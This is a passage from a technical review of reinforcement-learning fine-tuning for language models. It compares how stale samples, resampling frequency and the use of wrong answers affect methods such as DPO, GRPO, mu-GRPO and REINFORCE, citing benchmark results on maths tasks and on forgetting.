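Several other experiments varied only how often the model generated new answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems, then tested it on the Math500 benchmark. DPO trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the correct one relative to the wrong one.

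| Training | Model that generates answers is updated | Math500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 |
| DPO | Never | 53.7 |
| DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 |
| DPO | Every step | 58.7 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 |

Updating the generating model every 100 steps was enough to get the whole benefit. The four versions with updates differ from one another by about one standard error (1.1 to 1.3 points).

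In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 4,096 updates and averaged its accuracy over five maths benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 47.3% with new answers every four updates to 41.8% with new answers every 1,024, because the policy had changed so much that PPO's clipping removed much of the gradient. Four other models also lost between 4 and 9 points.

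Relaxing the clipping let the model learn faster at first, but training later collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to wrong answers that the policy had almost stopped producing. Once one token in such an answer has become very unlikely, the current policy rarely reaches the text after it, but training keeps lowering the probability of that text. Their method, μ-GRPO, relaxes the clipping and ignores any wrong answer containing a token whose probability has fallen below a ten-thousandth of its original value.

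With μ-GRPO, drawing answers eight, four, two or one times during training gave 47.3%, 48.0%, 46.1% and 45.7%. All four runs had the same number of updates and sampled answers, so the comparison isolates staleness. A single draw cost about 2 points relative to the best schedule. (The scores come from whichever checkpoint did best on the same benchmarks, so small differences may not be reliable.)

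Chaudhry's single-draw RFT may have done worse partly because it trained repeatedly on the same few thousand answers to at most 100 prompts. Tian and colleagues had far more prompts and did not reuse answers this way.

In *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, Pan (2026) found that training can fail suddenly when the samples get too old. Pan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K with GRPO, using probability ratios capped at 2 to correct for stale samples. When the model generating the answers was set to update every 192 steps, accuracy climbed to about 81% and then collapsed by step 190 in all three runs, just before the update. The table gives average accuracy near the end of 300 steps for two of the seeds.

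| Generating model updated every | Other change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 96 steps | None | 85.7 |
| 192 steps | None | 60.5 |
| 192 steps | Learning rate reduced by a quarter | 82.4 |
| 192 steps | Learning rate halved | 78.9 |
| 192 steps | μ-GRPO's rules | 83.7 |
| 192 steps | Sampling temperature of 0.8 instead of 1 | 85.7 |

Sampling at a lower temperature helped because the policy's probabilities on the sampled answers drifted more slowly. After 110 steps, the KL divergence between the trained model and the model generating the answers was about half as large as at a temperature of 1. The number of updates is only a rough measure of staleness, because the safe number depends on how far each update moves the policy and how the method treats old wrong answers. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that, on a larger model, accuracy fell for GRPO and two of its variants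 when the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16.

Old samples can even help when rewards are graded. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, studied REINFORCE with new samples every S steps. With S = 1 this is the ordinary policy gradient, and with a very large S each stage becomes a full reward-weighted fit. They prove that the method reaches the best action for any fixed S if the learning rate is small enough, assuming a single state, a softmax policy, exact gradients, positive average rewards and one best action. The remaining error eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of gradient steps for any S.

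The choice of S matters more if the best action starts with a very small probability x. The ordinary policy gradient first moves towards the second-best action, which can make the best one even rarer. With three actions, escaping the second-best action takes at least on the order of 1/x² steps. If S is roughly proportional to 1/x, it takes at most on the order of (1/x) log(1/x) steps, because nearly fitting the reward-weighted distribution always raises the odds of the best action. This advantage depends on the second-best action having a positive reward, so it does not carry over directly to a 0/1 verifier.

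### Fresh samples without wrong answers

Chaudhry did not test an RFT that resamples at every step. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal did in *RL's Razor* (2025), although they mainly studied how much a model forgets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions using four methods. GRPO and filtered cloning used fresh samples. The other two methods used fixed answers from outside sources, one with wrong answers and one without.

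Filtered cloning on fresh samples gave results similar to GRPO's, both in how well the model learned the new task and in how much it forgot. The two methods that used fixed answers gave results similar to each other and caused more forgetting. In this experiment, using fresh samples mattered more than training on wrong answers. But the fixed answers also came from other sources, so the comparison does not show whether the extra forgetting came from the answers being fixed or from who or what wrote them.

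Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theorem that, for a 0/1 reward, policy gradient converges to the successful policy closest to the starting one in KL divergence. Their argument treats training as alternating between reweighting the policy by reward and projecting the result, as in reward-weighted regression. The closest successful policy keeps the probabilities of valid answers in their starting ratio, as does fully fitting the reweighted policy. Gradient ascent in small steps does not preserve that ratio, so the theorem does not describe a policy gradient that resamples after every small step.

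*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with REINFORCE on fresh samples and got a different result. Its version of REINFORCE used 0/1 rewards and no baseline, so it is also filtered cloning. The table gives the improvement in percentage points on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown.

| Model | Method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
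| Llama-3.1-8B | REINFORCE | 17.8 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 18.4 | 14.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | REINFORCE | 5.7 | 6.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 17.0 | 8.4 | 29.2 |

The two methods scored almost the same on instruction following with Llama, but very differently on Countdown with both models. GRPO's advantage function gives wrong answers negative weights and changes the relative weight of prompts, so either could explain the gap. Training lasted only two epochs, so REINFORCE may also have been improving more slowly towards a similar result.

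Chen and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, sampling new answers at the start of each epoch. The model forgot much less than when all the answers came from the initial model, so moderately fresh samples were enough to limit forgetting.

These experiments make it unlikely that infrequent resampling alone explains the 7.7-point gap between iterated RFT and GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues gained nothing by updating the generating model more often than every 100 steps, and Tian and colleagues lost only about 2 points with a single draw. But both used wrong answers throughout, and resampling may matter more without them. The large differences on Countdown, an arithmetic task somewhat like Chaudhry's, suggest that the gap comes from the use of wrong answers or the weighting of prompts. Running iterated RFT with the same total weight for every prompt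 would help distinguish between these two explanations.
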